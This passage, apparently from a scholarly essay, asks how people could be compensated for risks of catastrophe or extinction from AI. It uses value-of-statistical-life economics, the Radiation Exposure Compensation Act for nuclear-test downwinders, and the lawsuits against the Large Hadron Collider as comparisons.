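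Even so, the researcher's salary is not really hazard pay for the risk of extinction. A roofer who quits becomes safer, but a researcher who quits faces almost the same chance of extinction as before, because the company will probably hire someone else and its rivals will carry on. Since the job adds so little to the researcher's own danger, employers don't have to pay a premium for it. High salaries in AI therefore don't show what people would charge to accept a risk of extinction. A researcher might ask for more money to do work that seems wrong, but the extra pay would be compensation for a bad conscience rather than for physical danger.

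Wage studies have a similar limitation when economists apply them to the public. People who become roofers tend to mind heights least, so the premium reflects the preferences of people who accept the danger fairly readily. AI risk also falls on people who would never have taken a dangerous job, and a VSL based on wages may be too low for many of them.

### What a 1% risk of extinction might cost

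No market sets a price for the risk of extinction, so economists base one on the prices of smaller risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life. A 1% risk of death then corresponds to $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones points out that the $100,000 covers the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, the cost could be spread over those years at 5% to 10% of income a year.

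Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI safer. His model weighs the enjoyment people lose by consuming less against the lives they can expect to save. In the main version, AI brings a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. He values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

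With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of output. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life instead lowers it to 8.3%.

Jones recognises that his assumptions about safety spending are guesses, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He also compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was the right amount.

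A safety budget is different from compensation. If money could not reduce the risk, the best safety budget would be zero, but people would still face a 1% chance of death and could still ask for $100,000 each. Safety spending that works reduces the compensation they would be owed, and most people would probably prefer the lower risk to a cheque. In Jones's main case, the price of the remaining risk falls to about $67,000 a person.

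Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing for all humanity after AI has taken over the economy. The AI either serves people well, with consumption growing by 30% a year, or kills everyone. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would still give up about a quarter each year to remove both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

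Fast growth explains part of this. At 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years and far richer after that. But even with growth of 5%, the planner would give up 71%. Much of the rest comes from the high value of life in the model. Working backwards from the published results, today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life in the model is worth nothing. For an American, that level would be roughly a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth nearly 11 times a year's consumption, compared with 4.5 times on Jones's figures. The 87.5% is therefore best read as the result of some generous assumptions, but the case for spending much more on safety doesn't depend on it.

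### Why a large risk may have no price

Multiplying a risk of death by $10 million to get its price works only when the risk is small. The same method would price certain death at $10 million, which hardly anyone would accept.

Let *w* be everything a person has to spend over a lifetime and *u*(*w*) the well-being, or utility, that it brings. Death has a utility of 0. A person who accepts a probability *p* of death in return for a payment *m* gets *u*(*w* + *m*) by surviving and 0 by dying. The payment leaves their prospects as good as before if

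(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *m*) = *u*(*w*).

When *p* is small, *m* is close to *p* × *u*(*w*) ÷ *u*′(*w*), where *u*′(*w*) is the utility of one more dollar. The ratio *u*(*w*) ÷ *u*′(*w*) is the VSL, so the price rises in proportion to the risk. When *p* is large, life after the payment has to be much better to make up for the chance of dying, and each extra dollar improves life less than the one before.

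There may also be a limit, *U*, to how good money can make a life. The equation requires *u*(*w* + *m*) to equal *u*(*w*) ÷ (1 − *p*), which exceeds *U* when *p* is above 1 − *u*(*w*)/*U*. No payment is enough for a risk that high. For someone whose life is already 80% as good as money could make it, the threshold is 20%. At a risk of 25%, that person would need a life worth 0.8*U* ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07*U*.

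The table gives prices for a person with $2.5 million to spend over a lifetime and a VSL of $10 million. The prices assume that this person starts at 80% of the ceiling and that each doubling of their money halves the remaining distance to it.

| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
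| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $105,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $417,000 | $667,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $714,000 | $2 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $938,000 | $6 million |
| 19% | $1.9 million | $1.08 million | $38 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1.11 million | No sum is enough |

Simple multiplication is fairly accurate at a 1% risk of death, so this objection barely affects Jones's figure of $100,000. At 10% it gives half the acceptable payment, and at 19% it gives a twentieth. If Häggström is right that the risk from AI is well into double digits, the proper payment would be millions of dollars a person, or no amount would be enough.

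Nozick pointed out that no payment can make up for some injuries. If well-being has a ceiling, the same is true of some risks. In that case, a developer could in principle pay people enough to accept a 1% chance of death, but no payment would be enough for a 25% chance, so a rule requiring full compensation would in effect ban imposing that risk.

The limit is very uncertain. By Jones's figures, an average American is at about 82% of the ceiling, so the limit is about 18%. In the version of the model that Growiec and Prettner prefer, people today are already at about 99.5% of the ceiling, and the limit is below 0.5%. More wealth could then hardly improve people's lives, so their planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in return for growth of 30% a year.

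If today's consumption were 100 times the level at which life is worth nothing, rather than 47,000 times, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. With a logarithmic utility function, which has no ceiling, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. Even with this function, the price of a risk rises steeply with its size. A person with the same lifetime resources, a VSL of $10 million and logarithmic utility would want about $4.3 million to accept a 20% risk and $134 million for a 50% risk.

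A ceiling means that a company could fully compensate poorer people for risks that no sum would persuade a richer person to take. Someone with half as much money as the person in the table would start at 60% of the ceiling, so their limit would be 40%. This unpleasant consequence seems more like a reason to doubt that full compensation makes a risk permissible than a reason to endanger the poor.

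### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

The table's last two columns differ because a person's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a danger, but not what they can demand for accepting it. Someone with $2.5 million can't pay more than that, even to escape certain death. The two prices are almost the same for a small risk, but at a 10% risk the person would pay $714,000 to avoid it and want $2 million to accept it.

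Which price matters depends on who has the right to decide. If developers may create the risk, the public has to pay them to stop, and the relevant figure is what people would pay to avoid it. If people have a right not to be endangered, developers have to buy their agreement, and the relevant figure is what people would accept. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, calculates what it would be worth paying to reduce or remove a danger. That figure is the right one for a safety budget, but it will usually be too low for compensation, especially if the risk is large.

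### When the heirs would die too

The equation assumes that money has no value after death. That is too pessimistic for an ordinary dangerous job, because a miner's savings and life insurance go to the family if the miner dies. After human extinction, no family would be left to receive them.

Suppose the person in the table values the outcome of an ordinary death at 0.2*U* instead of 0, because the family would be provided for. Dying then means a loss of 0.6*U*, compared with 0.8*U* if the family dies too. For small risks, this person would accept $7.5 million per statistical life for ordinary danger but would want $10 million for a risk of extinction. Wage studies measure the price of risking a death that leaves other people alive, so a VSL taken from them is too low for extinction, even before counting a parent's concern for the children's lives.

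Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept a higher risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its survival, because having children offers some protection against one person's death but none against everyone's. They suggest that this difference has evolutionary roots. It is another reason to doubt that we can work out the price of endangering everyone together from a million separate decisions to take dangerous jobs.

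The timing of a payment also matters more when the risk is extinction. A worker can put hazard pay into a pension or a child's education and expect it to do some good even if the worker dies young. Savings of either kind are worth nothing if everyone dies first, so compensation for this risk is worth most to people who receive it early and spend it soon.

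## Payments to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests

Families who lived near the government's nuclear tests in the 1950s received no payment at the time, unlike American troops, who receive danger pay while they are in danger. Congress first offered money to some of the families in 1990, after the courts had rejected their claims.

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Between 1951 and 1962 it carried out 100 more tests at or above ground level at the Nevada Test Site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). The largest was about five times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions threw radioactive material into the air, and the wind carried this *fallout* to farms and towns in southern Utah, northern Arizona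 and south-eastern Nevada. People breathed it in, and children drank it in milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. The residents became known as *downwinders*.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the tests, adopted a safety plan and a public information plan for each series. When the Tenth Circuit ruled on the residents' lawsuit in *Allen v. United States* (1987), Judge McKay listed the faults the trial judge had found in those plans. The agency gave radiation badges to only some residents and did not assess how much fallout people had inhaled. It also decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". With a warning, residents could have stayed indoors or stopped drinking local milk.

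### Why the lawsuit failed

The downwinders sued the government in August 1979, 28 years after the first Nevada test. The 1,192 plaintiffs blamed fallout for some 500 deaths and injuries. They accused the government of negligence in running the tests, measuring the fallout and failing to warn people about it. Judge Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah tried 24 typical claims first. In his ruling, *Allen v. United States* (1984), he asked whether fallout had more likely than not caused each illness. He decided nine claims for the plaintiffs and 14 for the government, and left one open.

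The Tenth Circuit threw out all nine awards without deciding whether fallout had caused the cancers. Congress lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but makes an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve a judgement about policy. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion. After Jenkins ruled, the Supreme Court read it very broadly in a case about aircraft inspections. The appeals judges thought the government probably could have made better plans to protect the downwinders, but the exception protected its choice of plan.

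The plaintiffs might have won if they had shown that an official had disobeyed a specific instruction in a plan, but they found no example. Perversely, the less a safety plan requires of officials, the harder it is to sue over it. An American government agency building its own advanced AI could protect itself from lawsuits by keeping its safety rules vague.

McKay reluctantly agreed with the result, writing that the cancer victims alone had borne the consequences of the agency's choices and that only Congress could help them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada noted in *Roberts v. United States* (1989).

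### How the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act works

Congress passed the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990) two years later. It has changed the details since, but the method is the same. Under the current version of the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), a downwinder has to document three things:

1. **Place.** The person was in Utah, Idaho or New Mexico, or in certain counties of Nevada and Arizona.
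2. **Time.** The person was there for at least a year between 21 January 1951 and 6 November 1962, or for the whole of the period from 30 June to 31 July 1962, when the last open-air tests in Nevada took place. In New Mexico the year can fall as early as September 1944, so that it takes in Trinity.
3. **Disease.** The person later developed one of 19 listed kinds of cancer, at least two years after first exposure for leukaemia and five years for the others.

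Anyone who meets these conditions gets $100,000. Claimants don't have to show that fallout caused the cancer, that any official was careless or that they received a particular dose of radiation. The Justice Department must resolve reasonable doubts in the claimant's favour, decide within 12 months and pay within six weeks of approving a claim. If the person has died, the money goes to the husband or wife or, if there is none, to the children, parents, grandchildren or grandparents, in that order. People who accept the payment give up any other claim over the same exposure against the government or its contractors.

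Workers and soldiers who took part in the tests also get $100,000 if they developed a listed cancer, and so do uranium workers with certain lung and kidney diseases.

### Between paying the harmed and paying the exposed

Under Nozick's second rule, only people whom a risky act harms receive payment, and under his third, everyone exposed to the risk does. The Act falls between the two. Suppose fallout had the same effect in a county of 10,000 people as Handfield and Pisciotta's chemical, raising the share who develop a listed cancer from 10% to 15%. The fallout would have caused 500 of the 1,500 cancers, but no patient could show that theirs was more likely than not one of them, so all 1,500 would lose in court.

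The Act pays all 1,500 people who got cancer, which costs $150 million, or $300,000 for each of the 500 cancers attributed to fallout. Two-thirds of the money goes to people the fallout didn't harm, and that share is larger if fallout caused fewer than 500 cancers. The 8,500 people who stayed well get nothing, although they faced the same danger.

The reasons Congress gave for paying downwinders who fell ill would also justify paying those who didn't. Congress found that the government had put people's health "at risk to serve the national security interests of the United States", set out to make "partial restitution" for the burdens they had borne, and apologised to them and their families. None of this depends on anyone falling ill, which gives some support to the idea that a state owes something for exposure alone. But Congress chose not to pay healthy downwinders, although its apology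 covers them.

Healthy downwinders have a promise of $100,000 if they fall ill, which resembles the guarantee that McCarthy would allow someone who creates a risk to offer instead of money. It is a poor guarantee, because Congress first made it decades after the exposure and the last day for filing claims is 31 December 2027. Unless Congress extends that deadline, a downwinder who gets cancer in 2028 will receive nothing. The Act also forbids downwinders from selling their claims in advance, which Nozick suggested a factory's neighbours might do.

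### The lapse in 2024 and the renewal in 2025

KSL's *Spending bill to restart, expand compensation for Utahns exposed to nuclear fallout* reported that by 2024 the Act covered ten counties in southern Utah. The Senate passed an extension that March, but by late May the Speaker of the House had not put it to a vote, according to Warnock's *Compensation Begins* (2024). The Act expired in June, and the government took no new claims for about a year.

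Congress revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act on 4 July 2025 as part of a tax and spending law. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri led the effort, and Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) describes the years of lobbying behind it. The new version added New Mexico, Idaho and the rest of Utah. It also raised payments to $100,000, from $50,000 for downwinders and $75,000 for people who took part in the tests (KSUT, *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act is renewed*, 2025). The law now also covers people with listed cancers who lived, worked or went to school near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. They get at least $50,000 each, or their survivors get $25,000. The fund closes at the end of 2028.

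On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion since the renewal. It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000. Most of the others were probably still pending, since the department's *AWARDS TO DATE 05/11/2026* (2026) listed only two denials among the first 30,323 claims under the new law. The Congressional Research Service counts 51,994 approved claims worth $3.4 billion from 1990 to 24 August 2026. Downwinders account for 31,175 of those claims and $1.75 billion of the money.

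Congress expected the fund to be much smaller when it authorised a total of $100 million in 1990, enough to pay 2,000 downwinders. For the 2026 fiscal year alone, the government set aside nearly $2.2 billion, according to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*.

The law may change again. Lohmann (2026) reported in July that members of Congress from both parties wanted to cover more communities, and that New Mexico campaigners thought the 2025 law did not go far enough. In August, Guam's delegate introduced a bill (Obee, 2026) that would raise the basic payment to downwinders to $150,000 (U.S. House, 2026).

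### One family's claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman born in 1935 lived in Salt Lake City from January 1955 to June 1956. She developed colon cancer in 1985 and died in 2005, survived by three children but no husband.

| | Original rules (1990) | Current rules (since July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | Not covered: only eight Utah counties were | Covered, with the rest of Utah |
| A stay of 18 months | Too short: two years required | Long enough: one year required |
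| Colon cancer | Not listed | Listed |
| Payment | Nothing | $100,000 |

Her children can now claim about $33,333 each if they file by the end of 2027 and can still find records of her address and illness. Her radiation dose is the same in both columns, so the result depends only on the eligibility rules Congress set.

If she had instead spent two years in Iron County, which the 1990 Act covered, and had developed breast cancer, she could have collected $50,000 herself in the 1990s. Her family would then get nothing more today, because the Act allows only one payment per person.

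### The defence of fixed payments

Paying a flat sum to anyone with a qualifying address and disease is crude, because a cancer caught early brings the same amount as one that kills a young parent. The sum is also small, at about 0.7% of the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life.

The best argument for the Act is what happened in *Allen*. The trial of 24 claims took 13 weeks, with 98 witnesses and more than 7,000 pages of transcript. Jenkins then deliberated for 17 months and wrote a 225-page opinion. He had chosen typical cases in the hope of not having to try the other 1,168 claims, which would have taken about 12 years in court at the same pace. The plaintiffs ended up with nothing. Under the Act, officials approved some 14,000 claims in about 16 months, and a lawyer may charge no more than 2% of the payment for an initial claim.

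Fixed rules also make compensation more predictable. A downwinder with thyroid cancer can read the Act and know what to expect, whereas the *Allen* plaintiffs still couldn't know after eight years. Officials still check the documents, and under the rules in force before July 2025 they rejected about one downwinder claim in six. Some money goes to people whose cancer had another cause, but under the alternative, people whose cancer did come from the tests received nothing. Fixed rules seem better on balance, at least when the government that created the danger also kept poor records of it.

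### The cost of waiting

The Act is a discouraging precedent for compensating people whom a state endangers in a technological race, mainly because eligibility came so late. New Mexico's downwinders waited 80 years after Trinity to become eligible. The youngest people who could qualify as downwinders were 63 when Congress revived the programme. Many older downwinders had already died, and the government pays nothing for those who have no surviving relative of the kinds listed in the Act.

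Delay therefore saves the government money, whether or not anyone intends it. This is clearest for people who lived near nuclear waste. If they die before claiming, their families get half the minimum payment or less. Inflation has a similar effect because payments don't rise with prices. Prices have more than doubled since 1990, so the new $100,000 payment buys less than $50,000 did then.

The Act still excludes some people exposed to the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* points out that fallout spread across much of North America, according to newer modelling, and that the 2025 law leaves out Las Vegas. The United States also carried out 106 tests in the Pacific, including one at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands that was about 200 times as powerful as the largest in Nevada. American servicemen who took part in the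 Pacific tests can claim under the Act, but Marshall Islanders cannot, because a separate agreement between the two governments covers their claims. An American or Chinese AI project would also mostly endanger foreigners, who would have no representative to lobby for them in the country responsible.

The apology also came late, but perhaps it had to. Hayenhjelm argues that amends are sincere only if the wrongdoer means to stop, and a treaty had banned atmospheric tests since 1963. Even so, the United States was still testing underground when Congress apologised in 1990, and some underground tests had leaked radiation. A government still in an AI race would find it harder to apologise sincerely for taking part.

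### What could carry over to AI

Several parts of the Act would suit an AI disaster that most people survived. Suppose someone used an AI system to design a virus that killed a million people, and nobody could establish which company's system it was. A law could compensate the family of anyone who died of the disease in a listed place during listed months, without requiring proof of which system was used or that its developer was careless. At $100,000 per death, this would cost $100 billion, which a large government could raise. The government could then try to recover the money from those responsible, since the Act already lets it take over a claimant's right to sue others.

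Legislators could also improve on the Act by passing such a law before any disaster, which would remove most of the delay. But the lists would be difficult to write in advance. Officials can map where fallout settles, and doctors know which cancers radiation causes. If a cyberattack shut down hospitals in 50 countries, officials could not map the harm in the same way, and many of the deaths would look like ordinary ones.

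A law on this model could not compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim or pay it. It would also pay nothing if the danger passed without a disaster, because nobody would have a listed injury. The Trinity test exposed the people of New Mexico to fallout and, on the evidence available at the time, to a very small chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Eighty years later Congress agreed to pay those who developed cancer, but the Act pays nothing for having been exposed to the risk of atmospheric ignition.

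## The lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, both living in Hawaii, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets beneath the French–Swiss border. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, had built it to smash subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Sancho and Wagner thought the collisions might destroy the Earth. They sued before the collisions began, whereas the downwinders had sued decades after the first tests.

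In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii described three ways the plaintiffs, Sancho and Wagner, thought the collider could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth. Or it might create a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, which would set off another runaway reaction. Sancho and Wagner asked for an order stopping the collider and did not ask for money.

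The plaintiffs relied on an American statute that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". Judge Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the collider wasn't one. The United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than 10% of the $5.84 billion cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She did not rule on whether the collider was safe. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that policy disagreements belonged in the political process. That process offered people in Hawaii little protection, since American voters could at most have withheld the US share of the money.

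Wagner appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), this time because he lacked *standing*. To have standing, people must be suing over an injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges held that Wagner met none of these requirements. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", but had shown only that the experiments might have bad consequences. The American government didn't control the collider. And Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no ruling would bind it.

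The first of these grounds matters most for other catastrophic risks, but the judges gave it only a few sentences. They didn't discuss the physics or say how likely a disaster must be before the threat is credible, and the ruling is not a precedent.

According to Tan, the government had also argued that the injury wasn't personal to Sancho, because the collider could only affect him by destroying the whole world. Physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, made a similar argument on appeal in a brief that the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed for them. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt this argument, which is good, because it would protect whoever endangered the most people.

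### Why only an order could help

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, worked through the legal questions that the courts had avoided. He remarks that nothing in the law would stop people from suing CERN for damages after it had destroyed the planet, but in practice no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Even if a court survived, it would award very little, because American common law gives a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself. Statutes let relatives recover for their own losses, but this would not help if the relatives were also dead.

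The only useful remedy is therefore an *injunction*, a court order to stop, issued before any accident happens. Courts seldom issue injunctions against mere negligence. One reason is that they are used to deciding what the law is when everyone agrees what will happen, which is in dispute here. Another is that people who fear an accident can usually go to the police or a regulator. A man who gets drunk and fires guns in his front yard is negligent, but his neighbours can call the police instead of seeking an injunction. But no regulator had the power to stop CERN.

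Johnson found two old cases with opposite outcomes. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, though earlier blasts had damaged the house next door, because treating blasting as unlawful would put "an end to all public improvements". During the Second World War, a railway in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, in case the mountainside slid onto a train. The trial judge refused because the slide would have to happen just as a train was passing. In 1946 the appeals court reversed him. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely but said that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

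Nobody can take that sentence literally, because running a railway also gambles with human life. A literal reading would forbid everything that Sobel feared a strong right against risk would forbid. The Kentucky case was also much easier than the collider case, because landslides are familiar and equal numbers of experts had testified on each side.

A plaintiff who wants a quick order before a full trial can sometimes get one by raising "serious questions" and showing that refusal would hurt the plaintiff far more than the order would hurt the defendant. Anyone who alleges that the world will end meets the second condition, unless the judge discounts that harm for being unlikely, because everyone's death is far worse than a delayed experiment and thousands of idle workers. The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious, which in the collider case meant judging the physics.

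Other opponents tried European courts. A Swiss court dismissed a claim because CERN has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights received a request for an emergency order and rejected it in a short email that gave no reasons. CERN's treaties require it to offer arbitration or a similar process, but they leave the arrangements largely to CERN.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

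No judge could have checked the safety calculations. American judges normally screen scientific evidence by asking, among other things, whether the theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. Johnson shows that neither criterion works here. The only test that could prove the critics right would destroy the Earth, and the scientists whose acceptance would count were the ones who wanted to run the experiment. Almost any expert witness would also have a personal stake in the outcome, because they would fear either losing their career or being killed by a black hole.

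He therefore suggests that judges consider things they can understand, such as how new the theory is, how many assumptions the argument needs, whether colleagues punish doubters, and who employs the authors. The assurances about black holes looked weak by these measures. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists calculated that the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second if space had extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety study concluded that any such black holes would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. In 2004 two physicists, one of them a pioneer of the theory, called it an open question whether real black holes do this.

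CERN's 2008 argument relied instead on astronomy. Cosmic rays strike objects in space at least as violently as particles collide in the machine. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that the collider is safe, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might stay. But very dense stars called white dwarfs should trap such black holes, and two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, identified eight suitable white dwarfs that had survived. Mangano worked for CERN, and Giddings had already secured a visiting post there. Five CERN physicists made up the panel that endorsed their work. Johnson writes that it would have been a scandal if a drug company had approved its own product this way.

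The conflict of interest was real, but I would give the changing arguments less weight than Johnson does, if only because a disaster required all of them to fail together. The collider had to make black holes, the black holes had to last, they had to grow quickly, and the evidence from the stars had to be misleading. Signs of groupthink appear in safe projects as well as dangerous ones, so they justify an independent review but are weak evidence that the machine is dangerous. In 2000, the physicist Francesco Calogero had made a more useful suggestion, to appoint one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slim and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

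His most worrying example concerns an earlier collider on Long Island. In 1999 four physicists reviewed the danger from strangelets there and found, on one set of assumptions, that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000. They called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 5,000 amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths. The 1 in 5,000 figure was an upper limit, and the real risk may have been zero. Deciding whether such a limit is comfortable takes no knowledge of physics, and most people would have decided that it was not. After another physicist, Adrian Kent, criticised their paper, the four lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

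Running the collider would not have settled the argument quickly, because a black hole might take years to destroy the Earth. One critic calculated slightly more than five years. Giddings and Mangano put the minimum at 300,000 years in one scenario, which they then ruled out using the white dwarfs. Nozick's frightened listener, by contrast, knew that the danger would end with the month.

### What the end of the world would cost

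Judges who can't assess the physics might still be able to multiply the chance of disaster by its cost and compare the result with the benefits. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, tried this for the Long Island collider in a 2004 book, and Johnson criticized his calculation in detail.

Posner started from studies of dangerous jobs, which at the time put the value of a statistical life at around $5 million. He cut this to $50,000 because people want disproportionately large payments to accept large risks, and he supposed that they would want disproportionately small ones, or none, for tiny risks. Six billion lives at $50,000 each come to $300 trillion. He doubled that to $600 trillion to allow for future generations, then discounted it to $500 trillion. At a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million. The collider would bring $2.1 billion in benefits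 and cost $1.7 billion, so after subtracting the expected loss, the world would be $100 million worse off.

Johnson replaced Posner's guesses with others that seemed just as reasonable. With slightly larger benefits and each life valued at $35,000, the same collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it still leaves a net benefit of about $950 million.

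He also rejects the figure of $50,000 per life and returns to $5 million, because a person killed by a one-in-a-billion accident is just as dead as one killed by a likely accident. At $5 million each, six billion lives come to $30 quadrillion.

The equation for pricing a risk of death supports Johnson here. For small risks, the price per unit of risk levels off at the ordinary value of a statistical life instead of falling towards zero. People may well ignore a one-in-a-million risk, perhaps because it isn't worth thinking about, but that is a weak reason for somebody else to value their lives at a hundredth of the usual figure.

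The table shows the expected loss for six billion people, leaving out future generations. The probabilities are only illustrations.

| Chance of destroying the Earth | At $50,000 a life | At $5 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $6 billion | $600 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $300 million | $30 billion |
| 1 in 50 million | $6 million | $600 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $300,000 | $30 million |

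At a risk of 1 in 50 million, the expected harm is negligible next to the collider's budget if we use Posner's value, but about as large as the whole American contribution if we use Johnson's. A hundredfold change in the probability would matter just as much as the choice between those values. If CERN had paid people for their exposure at $5 million a life, each person would have received 10 cents at a risk of 1 in 50 million, or $100 at 1 in 50,000.

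Counting future people could make the potential loss far larger than any of these figures. Johnson multiplies $129,000 for each year of life by six billion people and the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth, and gets $3.87 septillion. A 1 in 50 million chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $77 quadrillion. He concludes that cost–benefit analysis is of little help in the case. It can't settle the case for a judge, but it does show that the probability of disaster needs the closest scrutiny. Posner and Johnson disagree about the value of a life by a factor of 100, but estimates of the probability differed by vastly more. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰.

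### When the safety argument may be wrong

A figure as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be taken at face value, for a reason set out by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance of it *if the argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

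Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of disaster is 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the expert's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the risk the expert calculated. If the world is valued at $30 quadrillion, the expected loss rises from $30 million to about $3 billion.

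Serious flaws in published research are not that rare. Johnson reports figures that Ord and colleagues collected, including a retraction rate of at least 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database and errors in about 11% of the statistical results in two leading journals.

The formula's weak point is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. That chance could be very small, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the second part of the formula would be 1 in 10 billion and would hardly matter. The formula therefore shows that a calculation can't justify much more confidence in safety than people have in the calculation itself, without showing that the collider was dangerous.

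The Manhattan Project physicists who considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere seem to have understood this. They did the calculation before the Trinity test, and Los Alamos National Laboratory later released their 1946 report. They feared that a bomb might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily when they collide.

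The losses were always larger than the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that reaching the necessary temperature would take far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering. But they found the small margin of safety at extreme temperatures disquieting. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world. They closed by calling for further work, citing the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments.

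Scientists at Los Alamos correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 scientists at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. It exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the predicted five because their model had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone and killed one of the crew.

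### Where AI differs from the collider

Nearly all particle physicists thought the collider's risk was negligible, and its best-known critics came from other fields. With AI, some of the most prominent warnings come from the people building it, such as the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. People who warn about their employer's product are normally more believable than people who vouch for it, although a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is.

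Higher probability estimates also answer a common objection to taking such cases seriously, known as "Pascal's mugging", that people could block almost anything by alleging a large enough disaster, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the objection for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Higher estimates remove the disagreement between Posner and Johnson as well, since Posner's reason for using $50,000 applied only to minute risks.

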